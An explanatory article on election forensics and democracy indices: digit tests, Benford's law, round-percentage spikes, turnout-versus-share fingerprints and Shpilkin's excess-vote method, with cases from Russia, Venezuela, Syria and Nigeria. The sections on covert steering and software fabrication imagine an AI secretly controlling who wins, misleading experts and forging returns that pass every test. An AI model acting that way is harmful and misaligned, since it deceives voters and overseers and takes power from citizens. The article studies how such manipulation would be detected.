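# Election Forensics and Democracy Indices: How They Detect Manipulation, and Whether They Could Detect Covert Steering by AI

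## What election forensics and democracy indices try to detect

Election forensics is the statistical analysis of published election returns to find patterns that suggest fraud. Democracy indices are broader in scope. They turn the judgments of country specialists, often combined with factual records, into scores for an election or a whole political system. Two academic examples are V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a Gothenburg-based project that rates countries every year, and the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity (PEI) index, which scores single elections from 0 to 100. Both kinds of tool help assess whether the people in power owe their position to the voters, but they use different evidence, so one can detect government cheating that the other misses.

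The returns themselves look wrong in Syria's 2014 presidential election. The authorities reported that Bashar al-Assad won 88.7 percent of 11,634,412 ballots. Gelman (2014), a statistician, passed on Anatoly Vorobey's observation that Assad's reported vote count was exactly 88.7 percent of the total, 10,319,723.4, rounded to a whole number. The counts for the two other candidates and the invalid ballots also matched percentages with one decimal place. A tenth of a percentage point was about 11,600 votes, so an honest count would match such a percentage exactly only about once in 11,600 tries. The pattern raises the suspicion that someone chose the percentages first and calculated the votes from them.

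A government that decides who may run has less need to tamper with the ballots. Schedler (2002) notes in *The Menu of Manipulation* that in Iran, state agencies and religious authorities examine the revolutionary credentials of would-be candidates. Whether or not Iran's own counts are honest, a state that screens candidates this way could count every vote correctly with less risk of losing power. Its returns would then look honest because the count was honest. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, give Botswana and the 1994 Mexican election as examples of unfair contests in which the opposition could run and the voting was reasonably or even technically clean, but the governing party had overwhelmingly more money and media access.

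### The stages of an election, and who can see them

We can divide an election into six stages: the rules and the candidates, the campaign and the information voters get, the voting, the counting, the reporting of results, and who governs. Schedler describes a similar chain of seven links, from the powers of the elected office to what happens after the winner takes it. Schedler compares a gross violation of any link to multiplication by zero, because it makes the whole election undemocratic however well the other links hold.

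| Stage | One way to rig it | Trace in precinct returns | PEI headings | V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and candidates | Bar a rival | None that a test could separate from unpopularity | Laws, boundaries, voter and party registration | Parties and candidates can form and compete; everyone can vote |
| Campaign and information | Keep opponents off the air | As above | Media coverage, campaign finance | Freedom of speech, media and civil society |
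| Voting | Stuff ballot boxes | Often | Procedures, voting process | Free and fair elections |
| Counting | Move votes between candidates | Sometimes | Vote count | Free and fair elections |
| Reporting | Invent the totals | Sometimes, if the returns are detailed | Results | Free and fair elections |
| Who governs | Let a general overrule the cabinet | None | None | Elected officials hold power in fact |

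The PEI headings come from the Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Integrity Global Report 2023* (2023). The table leaves out one of the report's eleven headings, electoral authorities, which cuts across several stages. Experts respond to short statements under each heading. The statements in the Electoral Integrity Project's *PEI Index Core Questions* cover matters such as whether boundaries favoured incumbents and whether some citizens were missing from the register. V-Dem's definition comes from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

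Forensics covers only a small part of the table, but it has advantages there. *A Guide to Election Forensics* (Hicken and Mebane, 2017) points out that the analyst works from the official record, can examine every polling station, including those that observers cannot reach, and can attach a margin of error to the conclusion. The method depends on a published record, though, and some countries announce only the winner or a national total, which leaves almost nothing to analyze.

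Venezuela's 2024 election is an extreme case of withholding results. According to International IDEA's *Venezuela* (2024), a briefing from an intergovernmental body that supports elections, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner by 51 percent to 44 and never substantiated the figures. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had sent observers, wrote in its final report (2025) that the council had still not published results by polling station. The opposition released detailed counts. Kronick (2024), in *On the validity of vote counts published by the Venezuelan opposition*, argued that these could hardly be forgeries, since Venezuela's voting machines print a receipt for each voter and a tally sheet for each machine. The state had also barred a leading opposition figure, María Corina Machado, from running, so the election went wrong at the first stage as well as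 the fifth.

Most measures of elections leave out the last row of the table. James argues in *What makes an election a good election?* that an election should be judged by whether it lets citizens exercise meaningful political power, not only by whether officials followed the rules. V-Dem's definition includes a version of that idea, but none of PEI's eleven headings covers what the winners can do once in office.

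### Precinct returns and statistical tests

A precinct is the smallest unit for which an election authority reports votes, usually one polling station, and the precinct's return is the set of numbers that the authority publishes for it. Turnout means ballots cast divided by registered voters. Vote share means one candidate's votes divided by ballots cast. Here are the returns of an invented town with five precincts:

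| Precinct | Registered voters | Ballots cast | Votes for A | Turnout | A's vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 610 | 311 | 61% | 51% |
| 2 | 800 | 472 | 222 | 59% | 47% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 756 | 401 | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 900 | 540 | 265 | 60% | 49% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 950 | 650 | 95% | 68% |

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 registered voters in precinct 5 cast ballots, 300 of them for candidate A, and that a poll worker then added 350 extra ballots for A. The total would rise to 950 ballots, 650 of them for A, which would raise turnout from 60 to 95 percent and A's share from 50 to 68 percent. This is ballot stuffing, and much of election forensics consists of looking for turnout and a candidate's share rising together in this way.

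To call precinct 5 strange, an analyst needs a precise statement of what results to expect if nothing were wrong. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis. A crude one for this town would be that every registered voter turns out with probability 0.6, independently of everyone else. Turnout in a precinct of 1,000 would then have a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points, and would fall between 57 and 63 percent about 95% of the time. Turnout in precinct 5 is more than twenty standard deviations above the expected 60 percent. That makes it an anomaly, which is a departure from the pattern expected in an honest count, whatever the cause.

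The null hypothesis is surely false. But it assumed both that nobody cheated and that voters in all five precincts are alike and decide independently, and the calculation cannot show which assumption is wrong. Precinct 5 could be a barracks where the commander marched everyone to the polls, or the village where candidate A grew up.

Even with a perfect null hypothesis, some honest precincts will look odd by chance. A false positive is an honest precinct, or a whole honest election, that a test flags as suspicious. Analysts choose in advance what rate of false positives they will accept, commonly one in twenty. Mebane (2024), in *Election Forensics*, analysed Uganda's 2011 presidential election using data from 23,827 polling stations. Running a one-in-twenty test on each station would flag nearly 1,200 of them in an election with no fraud. Hicken and Mebane correct for this when they search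 maps for clusters of suspicious stations.

### Why an anomaly is not yet fraud

An analyst can calculate the effects of chance, but the effects of ordinary politics are harder to separate from fraud. Hicken and Mebane say the field's core challenge is to distinguish the effects of fraud from those of strategic behaviour, such as voters abandoning a favourite who cannot win for a candidate who might. This legitimate behaviour moves votes towards the leading candidates in some places more than in others. Hicken and Mebane report extensive evidence that such strategies affect the second digits of precinct vote counts, which fraud tests often examine. The strategies also affect estimates from more elaborate models of fraud.

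Extra information does not always settle whether a suspicious pattern is fraud. If the pattern disappears once the analyst accounts for local party strength, it may have reflected normal support for the party. But the party may also cheat where it is strong, in which case the adjustment hides the fraud. A related worry is that an anomaly may appear only because unlike regions were combined, which would make it weak evidence. Mebane examines this for Uganda in 2011 by plotting the returns as reported and again with the differences between provinces removed, and asks whether the anomaly is "brittle".

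The Syrian figures have a possible innocent explanation too. Officials could have counted the votes properly but passed on only rounded percentages, which a clerk then multiplied back into votes for the announcement. In that case, the true totals would be close to the published ones. The arithmetic is the same whether the figures were fabricated or just badly recorded. Adding up the precinct returns might have revealed which happened, but no one was able to do so.

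Hicken and Mebane advise running several tests and trusting a warning more when the tests agree. This works to the extent that the tests fail for different reasons. If strategic voting can set off two of them, their agreement adds little evidence of manipulation. Comparing the returns with something outside them is better still, and Mebane counts two methods of doing this as part of election forensics. In a parallel vote tabulation, observers collect results at polling stations and add them up independently of the authorities. In a risk-limiting audit, officials hand-count a random sample of paper ballots, continuing until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough.

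The absence of a suspicious pattern also does not show that an election was honest, because different kinds of fraud produce different patterns.

### Hybrid regimes, and the tools for studying them

A hybrid regime holds multiparty elections without giving the opposition a fair chance of winning power. Two of the most influential terms for varieties of hybrid regime date from 2002. Schedler's *electoral authoritarianism* describes a regime that holds elections and tolerates some competition, but violates minimal democratic norms so severely and systematically that it is not a democracy of any kind. *Competitive authoritarianism*, which Levitsky and Way introduced in the Journal of Democracy, is a narrower term for regimes in which the opposition competes seriously through elections and occasionally wins, but incumbents abuse the state to give themselves a large advantage.

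A regime that regularly bars its major rivals from elections falls outside Levitsky and Way's category of competitive authoritarianism, because they class such elections as noncompetitive. It can still fall within Schedler's category of electoral authoritarianism, which also includes what he calls hegemonic regimes, where the rulers are in no danger of losing.

Regimes like these are common. Schedler counted 58 electoral authoritarian states among 151 countries in 2001, leaving out Western Europe and Japan. V-Dem uses the category "electoral autocracy" for regimes that hold multiparty elections but fall short of its minimum for democracy. Nord and colleagues counted 57 of these at the end of 2025, home to 46 percent of the world's people. The two counts are based on different definitions and lists of countries, so their similarity is little evidence that the number of such regimes has held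 steady.

Election forensics developed in the 2000s, largely through studies of Russian and American election returns. In 2006 Mebane tried a second-digit test on recent American presidential elections. In 2008 Buzin and Lubarev studied the link between turnout and the leading candidate's share, and a year later Myagkov, Ordeshook and Shaikin published a book on fraud in Russia and Ukraine. Hicken and Mebane cite data by Kelley and Kolev on national elections between 1978 and 2004, in which 61 percent of countries had some known cheating and 27 percent had major problems.

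The two expert projects came in the following decade. The V-Dem Institute dates from 2012 and now draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its latest data run to the end of 2025, so they don't cover Russia's 2026 Duma election. PEI's coverage also begins in 2012. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Perceptions of Electoral Integrity, (PEI-11.0)* extends it to December 2024, for a total of 643 contests in 170 countries.

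### Covert steering

The designers of all these tools had human cheats in mind. Covert steering by an AI would mean that an AI system had hidden control over who wins or what governments decide, while elections and offices continued as before. The system might alter the count, influence voters, direct officeholders, or mislead the specialists who fill in the surveys. This case is hypothetical, but it resembles what Schedler calls tutelage, where elected representatives hold power on paper but obey people who answer to nobody. Schedler's examples are Portugal after the revolution of 1974 and Chile after Pinochet. In both countries, the people in control were officers of a known army, and a country specialist could name them.

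Forensic analysts rely largely on clues that come from human limitations. People who make up numbers tend to produce digit patterns that a natural process would not. Careless ballot-stuffers forget to include invalid ballots, so the favoured candidate's best precincts have suspiciously few of them. Large frauds also need accomplices, whose cooperation can show on a map as a cluster of odd precincts. Software that generated all of a country's returns at once would need far fewer accomplices, and it could run every published test on the returns before releasing them. Comparing the returns with paper ballots and tally sheets might still expose the fraud.

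Mebane defines election forensics as the use of statistics to determine whether results accurately reflect the intentions of the electors. If an AI had changed those intentions before the vote, an honest count would still reflect them accurately. V-Dem's definition requires elected officials to hold power in fact, but its experts have to judge this from what they can observe or learn from others. A minister who follows hidden instructions may sign the same papers and give the same speeches as one who does not.

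## Tests on digits and round percentages

An official can fake a result by writing false numbers on the return sheet, without touching a ballot. But people are bad at making up numbers, and digit tests check for the patterns they tend to leave. These tests need only the vote counts, so they are useful in countries that have no past results for comparison and no reliable census or voter register.

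### Last digits

Whether a candidate gets 311 votes in a precinct or 318 depends mostly on accidents, such as a few voters being ill or a bus running late. So in a large set of honest counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should be the last digit about a tenth of the time. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, prove that this holds under weak conditions. On a curve showing how likely each vote count is, high last digits are slightly favoured where the curve rises, so that 319 is more likely than 310, and low last digits are favoured where it falls. These two effects cancel out if the curve starts and ends close to zero and is nearly straight over each stretch of ten votes, whatever its overall shape.

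The result does not hold when counts bunch together, with a standard deviation below about 10, or when many counts are very small. A candidate who gets between zero and five votes in most villages will have too many low last digits. Beber and Scacco therefore advise against using the test on minor candidates or very small polling stations.

People who try to write random digits don't produce an even mix. In the experiments that Beber and Scacco review, subjects tended to favour 1, 2 and 3, avoided repeating a digit, and in some cases wrote too many neighbouring pairs such as 12 and 23. Boland and Hutchinson asked 458 students for 25 random digits each, and 70 percent of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row. Truly random sequences of that length would have no such repeats only 8 percent of the time, since each of the 24 digits after the first has a 0.9 chance of differing from the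 one before it, and 0.9²⁴ is about 0.08. Paying subjects to randomize well did not remove the bias, and in another experiment people who had taken a course in statistics did no better than the rest.

There is some evidence that real fraud also produces uneven last digits. The Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in American health research, examined three sets of suspect laboratory data whose authors later admitted or accepted wrongdoing. The last digits were unevenly distributed in all three sets but evenly distributed in comparable data that nobody suspected.

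Analysts usually run a chi-square test to judge whether last digits are too uneven. For each digit, they take the difference between the observed and expected number of appearances, square it and divide by the expected number, then add up the ten results. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 counts end in 0, where 100 would be expected, and that the other nine digits share the rest equally. The zeros contribute 40²/100 = 16 and the other digits add 1.8, so the total is 17.8. If all ten digits were equally likely, the total would exceed 16.9 only one time in twenty, so the test flags this set. With the same proportions in only 100 counts, the total would be 1.8 and the test would flag nothing.

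Beber and Scacco first tried the method on Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, where they knew of no suspicion of fraud, and found that the last digits appeared about equally often, as they should. They then tested Nigeria's 2003 presidential election, using handwritten return sheets from all 204 wards of Plateau state. An election observer had put Plateau in a group of states where results grew less credible as officials added them up. For the main opposition party's votes, the number of registered voters and the total vote, the chance of last digits this unevenly distributed in an honest count was below 1 in 10,000. For the governing party's votes, it was about 1 in 100.

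However, the excess was mostly in zeros, which laboratory subjects tend to avoid as a last digit. Without the counts that ended in zero, the remaining digits were not significantly uneven, and repeated digits were, if anything, too common. So the psychology of random numbers did not predict most of the pattern in Plateau state. Tired officials who rounded their counts could have produced the same zeros without favouring anyone.

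Beber and Scacco offer good evidence against innocent rounding as an explanation for the suspicious digits. If officials had simply rounded the totals, the party votes would often fail to add up to them, but the sheets with many addition errors were generally not the ones with suspicious digits. A cheat who starts from a round total and chooses party votes to fit it would produce sheets that add up. Beber and Scacco also compared two elections in Senegal. Zeros were unusually common in the disputed 2007 election but not in the 2000 election, which most people considered clean. This counts against a regional habit of rounding, but it is weaker evidence of fraud, because observers from the West African bloc ECOWAS judged the 2007 election sufficiently free and transparent.

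About one in seven Plateau wards reported turnout above 95 percent, and these were generally not the wards with unusual last digits. This makes sense if people cheated in different ways in different places. If a poll worker adds a handful of extra ballots to the box and then counts everything honestly, the last digit of the total will be as random as any other.

In real elections, analysts rarely know for certain which result sheets are false. Mack and Stoetzer avoid this problem in *Detecting election fraud* by using an experiment. They gave 104 participants the results of 90 polling stations from Canada's 2008 federal election and asked them to make a particular party win by up to 5 percent, 10 to 20 percent, or 40 to 50 percent, depending on the group. Participants had a financial incentive to make their fakes hard to spot.

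The last-digit test caught 21 percent of the fakes overall, but only one of the 26 in the group with the smallest margin. A test that gives false alarms one time in twenty would flag about one of every 26 untouched sheets.

The participants were no better than other people at making up random digits, and they avoided zeros and fives in particular. But many of them invented few numbers. Some changed the results at only a handful of polling stations, since altering a single large one could be enough to win. Others changed the leading digit and left the last one alone. Some swapped their party's votes with the winner's, so the last digits on the sheet all came from real counts. The test is best suited to catching officials who invent whole sheets of numbers, and people who cheat may seldom need to do that. The shortage of zeros in the laboratory is also hard to reconcile with the excess in Plateau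 state. Officials with little fear of prosecution may not try to make their numbers look random.

### Second digits and Benford's law

Benford's law describes the digits of many numbers that grow by multiplication or come from a mixture of scales. If a balance of 100 dollars doubles every year, it takes twelve months to reach 200 but only about seven more to reach 300, so it begins with 1 more often than with 2. Under the law, the probability that a number begins with the digits n is log₁₀(1 + 1/n). The first digits of vote counts rarely follow it, partly because officials limit the size of precincts. Mebane and others therefore look at the second digit.

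A number has d as its second digit if it begins with 1d, 2d and so on up to 9d. The probability of this is the sum of nine terms:

P(d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), with k running from 1 to 9

For d = 0, the terms fall from log₁₀(1 + 1/10) = 0.041 to log₁₀(1 + 1/90) = 0.005, and they add up to 0.120. The full set of expected frequencies is:

| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
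|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (%) | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.5 |

An analyst can run the same chi-square test with these figures, expecting 120 zeros and 85 nines in every 1,000 counts. A simpler test checks whether the average second digit differs significantly from 4.187, the average under Benford's law.

Under Benford's law, the second digits differ only slightly in frequency, so the chi-square test needs a lot of data to detect a departure from it. If each second digit appeared exactly 100 times in 1,000 precincts, the counts would not fit Benford's law, but the chi-square statistic would be only about 12, below the threshold of 16.9. Perfectly even digits would exceed the threshold only with roughly 1,400 precincts or more.

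A more basic problem is that nobody has shown why honest vote counts should follow the pattern. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) make this objection in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* and support it with simulations. They simulated elections with 1,000 districts of varying size, in which voters chose whichever of two candidates was closer to their own views. They then repeated the simulations with fraud, moving between 0 and 30 percent of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. For every election, they tested both candidates' average second digit, using a threshold that should have given a false alarm one time in a hundred.

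The test flagged 57 of the 170 averages from honest elections (34 percent) and 68 of the 170 from fraudulent ones (40 percent). Because these rates are so close, a flag would have given an analyst almost no evidence of whether fraud had occurred.

The second-digit test did little better on real returns. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the November 2004 presidential runoff because of fraud that favoured Viktor Yanukovych, and ordered a new vote. Deckert and colleagues report that the second digits of Yanukovych's county totals averaged 4.37 in November and 4.28 in the December rerun. With 755 counties, the average must differ from the expected 4.187 by about 0.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the fraudulent November vote passes the test.

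Mebane (2011), in *Comment on “Benford’s Law and the Detection of Election Fraud”*, concedes Deckert and colleagues' main point, that a second-digit average significantly different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Los Angeles's presidential votes in 2000 and 2004 were far from the expected pattern, and Mebane writes that no reasonable person believes massive fraud went unnoticed there. But Mebane rejects the argument Deckert and colleagues give for this conclusion. Mebane objects that their simulations draw on normal distributions, whose second digits don't generally follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. Mebane also objects that they use units that are far too large, including simulated precincts of 10,000 and 20,000 voters and whole Ukrainian counties.

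The objection about size is not enough to defend the test, because in the simulations where districts averaged a realistic 1,000 voters, it flagged 26 of 70 averages without fraud and 31 of 70 with it. The objection about normal distributions is stronger, but it also counts against the test, because if the digits depend on how support is spread across precincts, an analyst has to know that spread to interpret the result.

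Mebane's own remedy is to work out which second digits voters' strategies in a particular election should produce, and to look for departures from those. This may work, but it gives up the method's main attraction, that it needed only the vote counts. Mack (2016), in *The Fingerprints of Fraud*, simulated several kinds of manipulation on Canadian returns and concluded that the Benford test could detect only very specific ones.

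In 2018, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, took note of an expert report, *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* (Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues, 2018). The report says there is no "physics" of voting from which to derive the digits to expect from accurate results. It cites research on German federal elections showing that accurate results can deviate far from Benford's law. It suggests learning the normal digits from an election in similar conditions that people believe to be honest. Even then, it would treat an anomaly only as support for other evidence, such as observers' reports. Proof requires more direct evidence, such as an audit of trustworthy paper records.

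### Round percentages

Russian polling stations report ballot counts, but higher authorities are likely to judge them by their percentages. In *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints* (2014), Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov looked for signs that officials had adjusted the counts to reach appealing percentages. They used data from seven federal elections between 2000 and 2012, each with more than 90,000 polling stations.

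A polling station often can't record an exact whole percentage. With 974 registered voters, for example, the closest it can get to 70 percent turnout is 682 voters, or 70.02 percent. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted every station whose turnout or leading candidate's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. These windows cover a tenth of the percentage scale, so a station's turnout would fall inside one by chance about one time in ten, as would the leader's share. The probability that at least one of the two does is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

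The 19 percent figure is only a rough guide, because at a station with exactly 100 registered voters every turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues left out stations with fewer than 100 voters or with results above 99 percent, and got a better estimate by simulating each election 10,000 times. In each run, every registered voter turned out with a probability equal to the station's reported turnout, and every ballot went to the leader with a probability equal to the leader's reported share. The chance variation, about 1.5 points of turnout at a station with 1,000 voters, is enough to scatter results around any percentage officials had aimed for, so the simulations show how many near-whole percentages to expect if nobody was aiming for them.

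In 2000 and 2003, the real number was within the expected range. In all five elections from 2004 to 2012, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most of these years and almost 2,000 in 2008. By the 19 percent rule, 90,000 stations would produce about 17,100 near-whole results, with a standard deviation of about 120. An extra 1,000 is therefore about eight standard deviations, even though it is a small share of the stations.

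Innocent rounding is a much weaker explanation here than in Nigeria. An official who rounds 682 to 680 will not usually produce a whole percentage, and the stations' paper protocols don't contain percentages. When Kobak and colleagues left out stations whose counts ended in zero, the excess shrank only slightly. They found no excess at half percentages such as 70.5, and none at whole percentages in recent elections in Spain, Poland and Germany. The simulations assume that people vote independently, which is not true of families, but simulating voters in groups of up to ten produced no excess either.

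The spikes appeared only above about 70 percent and were tallest at multiples of five, such as 75 and 80. More stations fell just above a whole number than just below it, as one would expect if officials raised the figures until they reached a target. Most of the excess came from 15 of Russia's 83 regions, which had about 30 percent of the voters. Kobak and colleagues think this suggests that regional election commissions encouraged the manipulation, or even gave instructions for it.

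They call the indicator irrefutable, and it is hard to think of an innocent process that would produce all of this. But it reveals little about how many votes were false. A station that reported 85 percent turnout might have had a true turnout of 84 percent or 50 percent, and many stations that falsified their results may not have chosen a whole number.

Bochsler and colleagues describe a related test, published by Arturas Rozenas in 2017, which checks whether vote shares such as 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75 turn up suspiciously often. The test uses only vote shares, so it doesn't require a reliable voter register. Some spikes are harmless, because simple fractions such as 1/2 and 2/3 come up often in very small precincts, where there are few ways to divide the votes. For example, a candidate can win exactly 50 percent of 12 ballots but not 51 percent. Any test for spikes has to allow for this, as Kobak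 and colleagues did by including the same divisions in their simulations.

### Venezuela's announced totals

Venezuela's electoral council announced its first results from the 2024 presidential election with 80 percent of the votes counted. It gave a total of 10,058,774 votes, divided as follows:

| | Announced votes | Percentage | Total multiplied by percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolás Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.2 | 5,150,092.288 |
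| Edmundo González | 4,445,978 | 44.2 | 4,445,978.108 |
| Others | 462,704 | 4.6 | 462,703.604 |

Every announced number is the figure in the last column, rounded to a whole vote. Syria's 2014 results show the same pattern. Here, an honest count for one candidate would match a one-decimal percentage this closely about once in 10,000 tries, and the counts for both main candidates would do so about once in 100 million. The figure for the others then follows almost automatically, because the three must add up to the total.

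In *What are the odds, II*, the mathematician Terence Tao treats such a coincidence as a problem in Bayesian statistics, which describes how new evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the alternative hypothesis and divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. According to Diario de Los Andes' *Terence Tao, ganador del Nobel de Matemáticas*, Tao gave the Spanish newspaper El País the same figure of 1 in 100 million. He said manipulation was a plausible explanation and chance was not, since a president could have told the council which percentages to announce.

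Suppose someone initially puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the council having made up the percentages first. If a council that did so would certainly announce numbers like these, the evidence multiplies the odds by 100 million, making them 100,000 to 1 in favour. If only one such council in a hundred would be careless enough to leave the numbers unadjusted, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour.

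It matters that the Venezuelan coincidence is so extreme. In Iran's 2024 presidential election, five reported totals were all multiples of 3, which has a probability of 1 in 243. But people would have been just as struck by multiples of 7, or by five totals ending in the same digit. With hundreds of such patterns possible, some are bound to turn up by chance. Even if a thousand patterns would have seemed as strange as the Venezuelan one, the chance of seeing any of them would be at most about 1 in 100,000.

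However, the calculation only compares fabrication with an ordinary count. These totals would fit just as well with the innocent explanation of the Syrian figures, that a clerk converted rounded percentages back into votes. The likelihood ratio between fabrication and clerical conversion is therefore close to 1, so the totals barely change the odds between them. Deciding between the two depends on other evidence, such as the opposition tally sheets that Kronick examined.

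### Fabrication by software

All of these tests rely on human number habits or on careless targets, such as round percentages. Beber and Scacco state that their test can detect numbers that officials made up without an algorithm. But if a count is equally likely to end in any digit, and a program adds a number that doesn't depend on that digit, the new count is also equally likely to end in any digit. A program that moved a small, randomly varying number of votes from one candidate to another in every large precinct would therefore leave the last digits evenly distributed. There would also be no reason to design it to reach 75 or 80 percent.

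Beber and Scacco argue that a digit test is still worth having because it makes fraud more trouble for officials who want to evade it. This is reasonable for officials who fill in sheets by hand, but less so for anyone with a spreadsheet. Bochsler and colleagues cite a case from Russia in which the average second digit fitted Benford's law almost perfectly and the average last digit fitted an even distribution just as well. Kirill Kalinin and Mebane, who reported it, thought the match was too good to be natural and suspected that the fraudsters had left it as a deliberate signature. An AI that altered the counts could avoid such a close match by making its digits as uneven as those of an ordinary honest election.

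## Turnout and vote-share patterns that reveal ballot stuffing

Ballot stuffing, which digit tests can miss, raises both a precinct's turnout and the favoured side's vote share. If this happens at enough precincts, an analyst can see it by plotting turnout against vote share, and can sometimes estimate how many ballots were added.

### How to read an election fingerprint

An election fingerprint is a plot with turnout on the horizontal axis and the winner's vote share on the vertical axis. In the simplest version, each precinct is one dot. With tens of thousands of precincts, the dots overlap, so analysts often divide the plot into small squares and colour each one by the number of votes in it.

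In an honest election, the dots usually form a compact, roughly oval cloud, because most precincts are fairly close to the national turnout and the national result. If officials stuff ballot boxes at some precincts, the dots for those precincts move up and to the right, and the cloud grows a tail towards the upper right corner.

Suppose that a precinct has 1,000 registered voters and that 400 of them cast ballots, 120 for the ruling party and 280 for other parties. The table shows what happens as a poll worker adds ballots for the ruling party:

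| Ballots added | Total ballots | Turnout | Ruling party's votes | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40% | 120 | 30% |
| 100 | 500 | 50% | 220 | 44% |
| 200 | 600 | 60% | 320 | 53.3% |
| 400 | 800 | 80% | 520 | 65% |
| 600 | 1,000 | 100% | 720 | 72% |

The ruling party's share rises more and more slowly because the 280 votes for other parties are still in the box, and even at 100 percent turnout it reaches only 72 percent. So ballot stuffing alone can't produce a result close to 100 percent unless hardly anyone voted for another party. Officials who want such a result have to take votes away from the other parties or invent the figures.

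*Statistical anomalies in 2011–2012 Russian elections revealed by 2D correlation analysis* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2012) plots the results of about 95,000 polling stations in Russia's 2011 parliamentary election. The main cloud for the governing party, United Russia, was at about 52 percent turnout and 30 percent of the vote. A long tail extended from it toward higher turnout and higher vote share, and a separate cluster near 95 percent turnout held about 3.5 million of the party's votes. The other parties' plots had neither feature. The cluster came from nine republics, including Chechnya, where United Russia's reported share was about 99.5 percent. Adding ballots to a box that started out like the one in the table could not produce a share anywhere near that high.

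The tail can also be faint or absent. In Turkey's 2017 constitutional referendum, the cloud was smeared towards the upper right, but *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (2017) describes the distortion as weak compared with recent Russian elections. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (2023) found no statistically significant sign of ballot stuffing, although it found other oddities in remote areas. Both papers fit a statistical model to the plot, whereas Shpilkin's method, which Russian analysts use most, needs only simple arithmetic.

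### Shpilkin's method

Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist, began analysing Russian election returns in 2007. According to a review of the method by the Russian news outlet Meduza (2026), he built on the work of John Brady Kiesling, an American diplomat who was the first to study how candidates' vote shares varied with turnout.

The method relies on the votes for the losing parties. If the cheats add ballots only for the ruling party, all the other votes are still genuine, and an analyst can use them to work out how many genuine votes the ruling party should have. Kobak and colleagues write this as a formula. Let f be the ruling party's votes at precincts with a given turnout, and g the votes for all other parties at the same precincts. In the honest core of the cloud, the ruling party gets a constant number of votes for each vote that goes to the others, so f = αg. The analyst calculates α there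 and applies it to all the precincts with higher turnout. Whatever the ruling party has beyond αg is the excess:

excess votes = Σ (f − αg), summed over every turnout level above the core

Suppose the poll worker in the example added 200 ballots, and that untouched precincts nearby had 40 percent turnout and 30 percent support for the ruling party. In those precincts, α = 120/280, or about 0.429. The stuffed precinct reports 320 votes for the ruling party and 280 for the others. The ruling party should have 0.429 × 280 = 120 votes, so the excess is 320 − 120 = 200, the number of ballots the poll worker added.

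Kobak and colleagues made this calculation for the 2011 election, separately for the urban and rural parts of almost every region. In each part, they took α from the lowest-turnout stations that together held 20 percent of the ballots. The excess came to about 11 million of United Russia's 32.4 million votes. Without those votes, the party's national share would have been about 39 percent instead of 49.3. They think 11 million is probably an upper estimate, since turnout and support may rise together to some extent without fraud.

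Estimating the excess region by region gives a much lower figure than treating the whole country as one cloud of polling stations. The other parties had about 33.3 million votes in 2011. If we assumed 30 percent support for United Russia nationwide, the party would have only 14.3 million genuine votes, and the excess would rise from 11 million to about 18 million. Some of the extra 7 million could be real support in regions where turnout and the party's popularity are both high. Some could be fraud in regions where it occurred even at the stations with the lowest turnout, because a regional calculation would count those votes as genuine.

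### When there is no honest core

The method assumes that many precincts counted honestly and that the analyst can find them. If officials cheated almost everywhere, the precincts with the lowest turnout are just the ones where officials cheated least, so α is too high and the estimated excess is too low.

Moving votes between parties can distort the core in the same way. If a poll worker in the example takes 100 of the other parties' 280 votes and gives them to the ruling party, its share rises from 30 to 55 percent while turnout stays at 40. The precinct's dot moves straight up and stays within the turnout range of the honest core. If half of the core precincts did this, α would be (120 + 220)/(280 + 180), or about 0.74, and the analyst would find an excess of only 113 votes at the precinct where 200 were stuffed. The analyst would therefore miss the switched votes and nearly half of the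 stuffed ones.

The method also goes wrong if officials add false votes for a second party. Ivan Shukshin, an election analyst and former student of Shpilkin's, argues in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed* (2026) that officials did this in 2026 for A Just Russia, a small nationalist party. The method counts each false vote for such a party as a genuine opposition vote, and therefore counts more of the ruling party's votes as genuine too.

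### When support rises with turnout for innocent reasons

The method also assumes that the ruling party's support would not rise with turnout in an honest election. *Reconstruction of falsified election results using Shpilkin integral method*, which presents a later version of the technique, states this as a hypothesis that overall turnout and the ruling side's result are independent. If the hypothesis is false, the method counts real votes as fraudulent. For example, in a village of 1,000 voters, 600 people might vote and 320 of them might really choose the ruling party. The village's return would be identical to the stuffed precinct's, so the method would discard 200 real votes.

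*On statistical researches of parliament elections in Russian Federation, 04.12.2011* (2012) suggests that opponents of the government may be keen to vote, while people who see it as the lesser evil often stay at home. Wherever more of these reluctant supporters vote, both turnout and United Russia's share will rise without any fraud. In that case, an analyst cannot separate the honest part of the cloud of points from the dishonest part.

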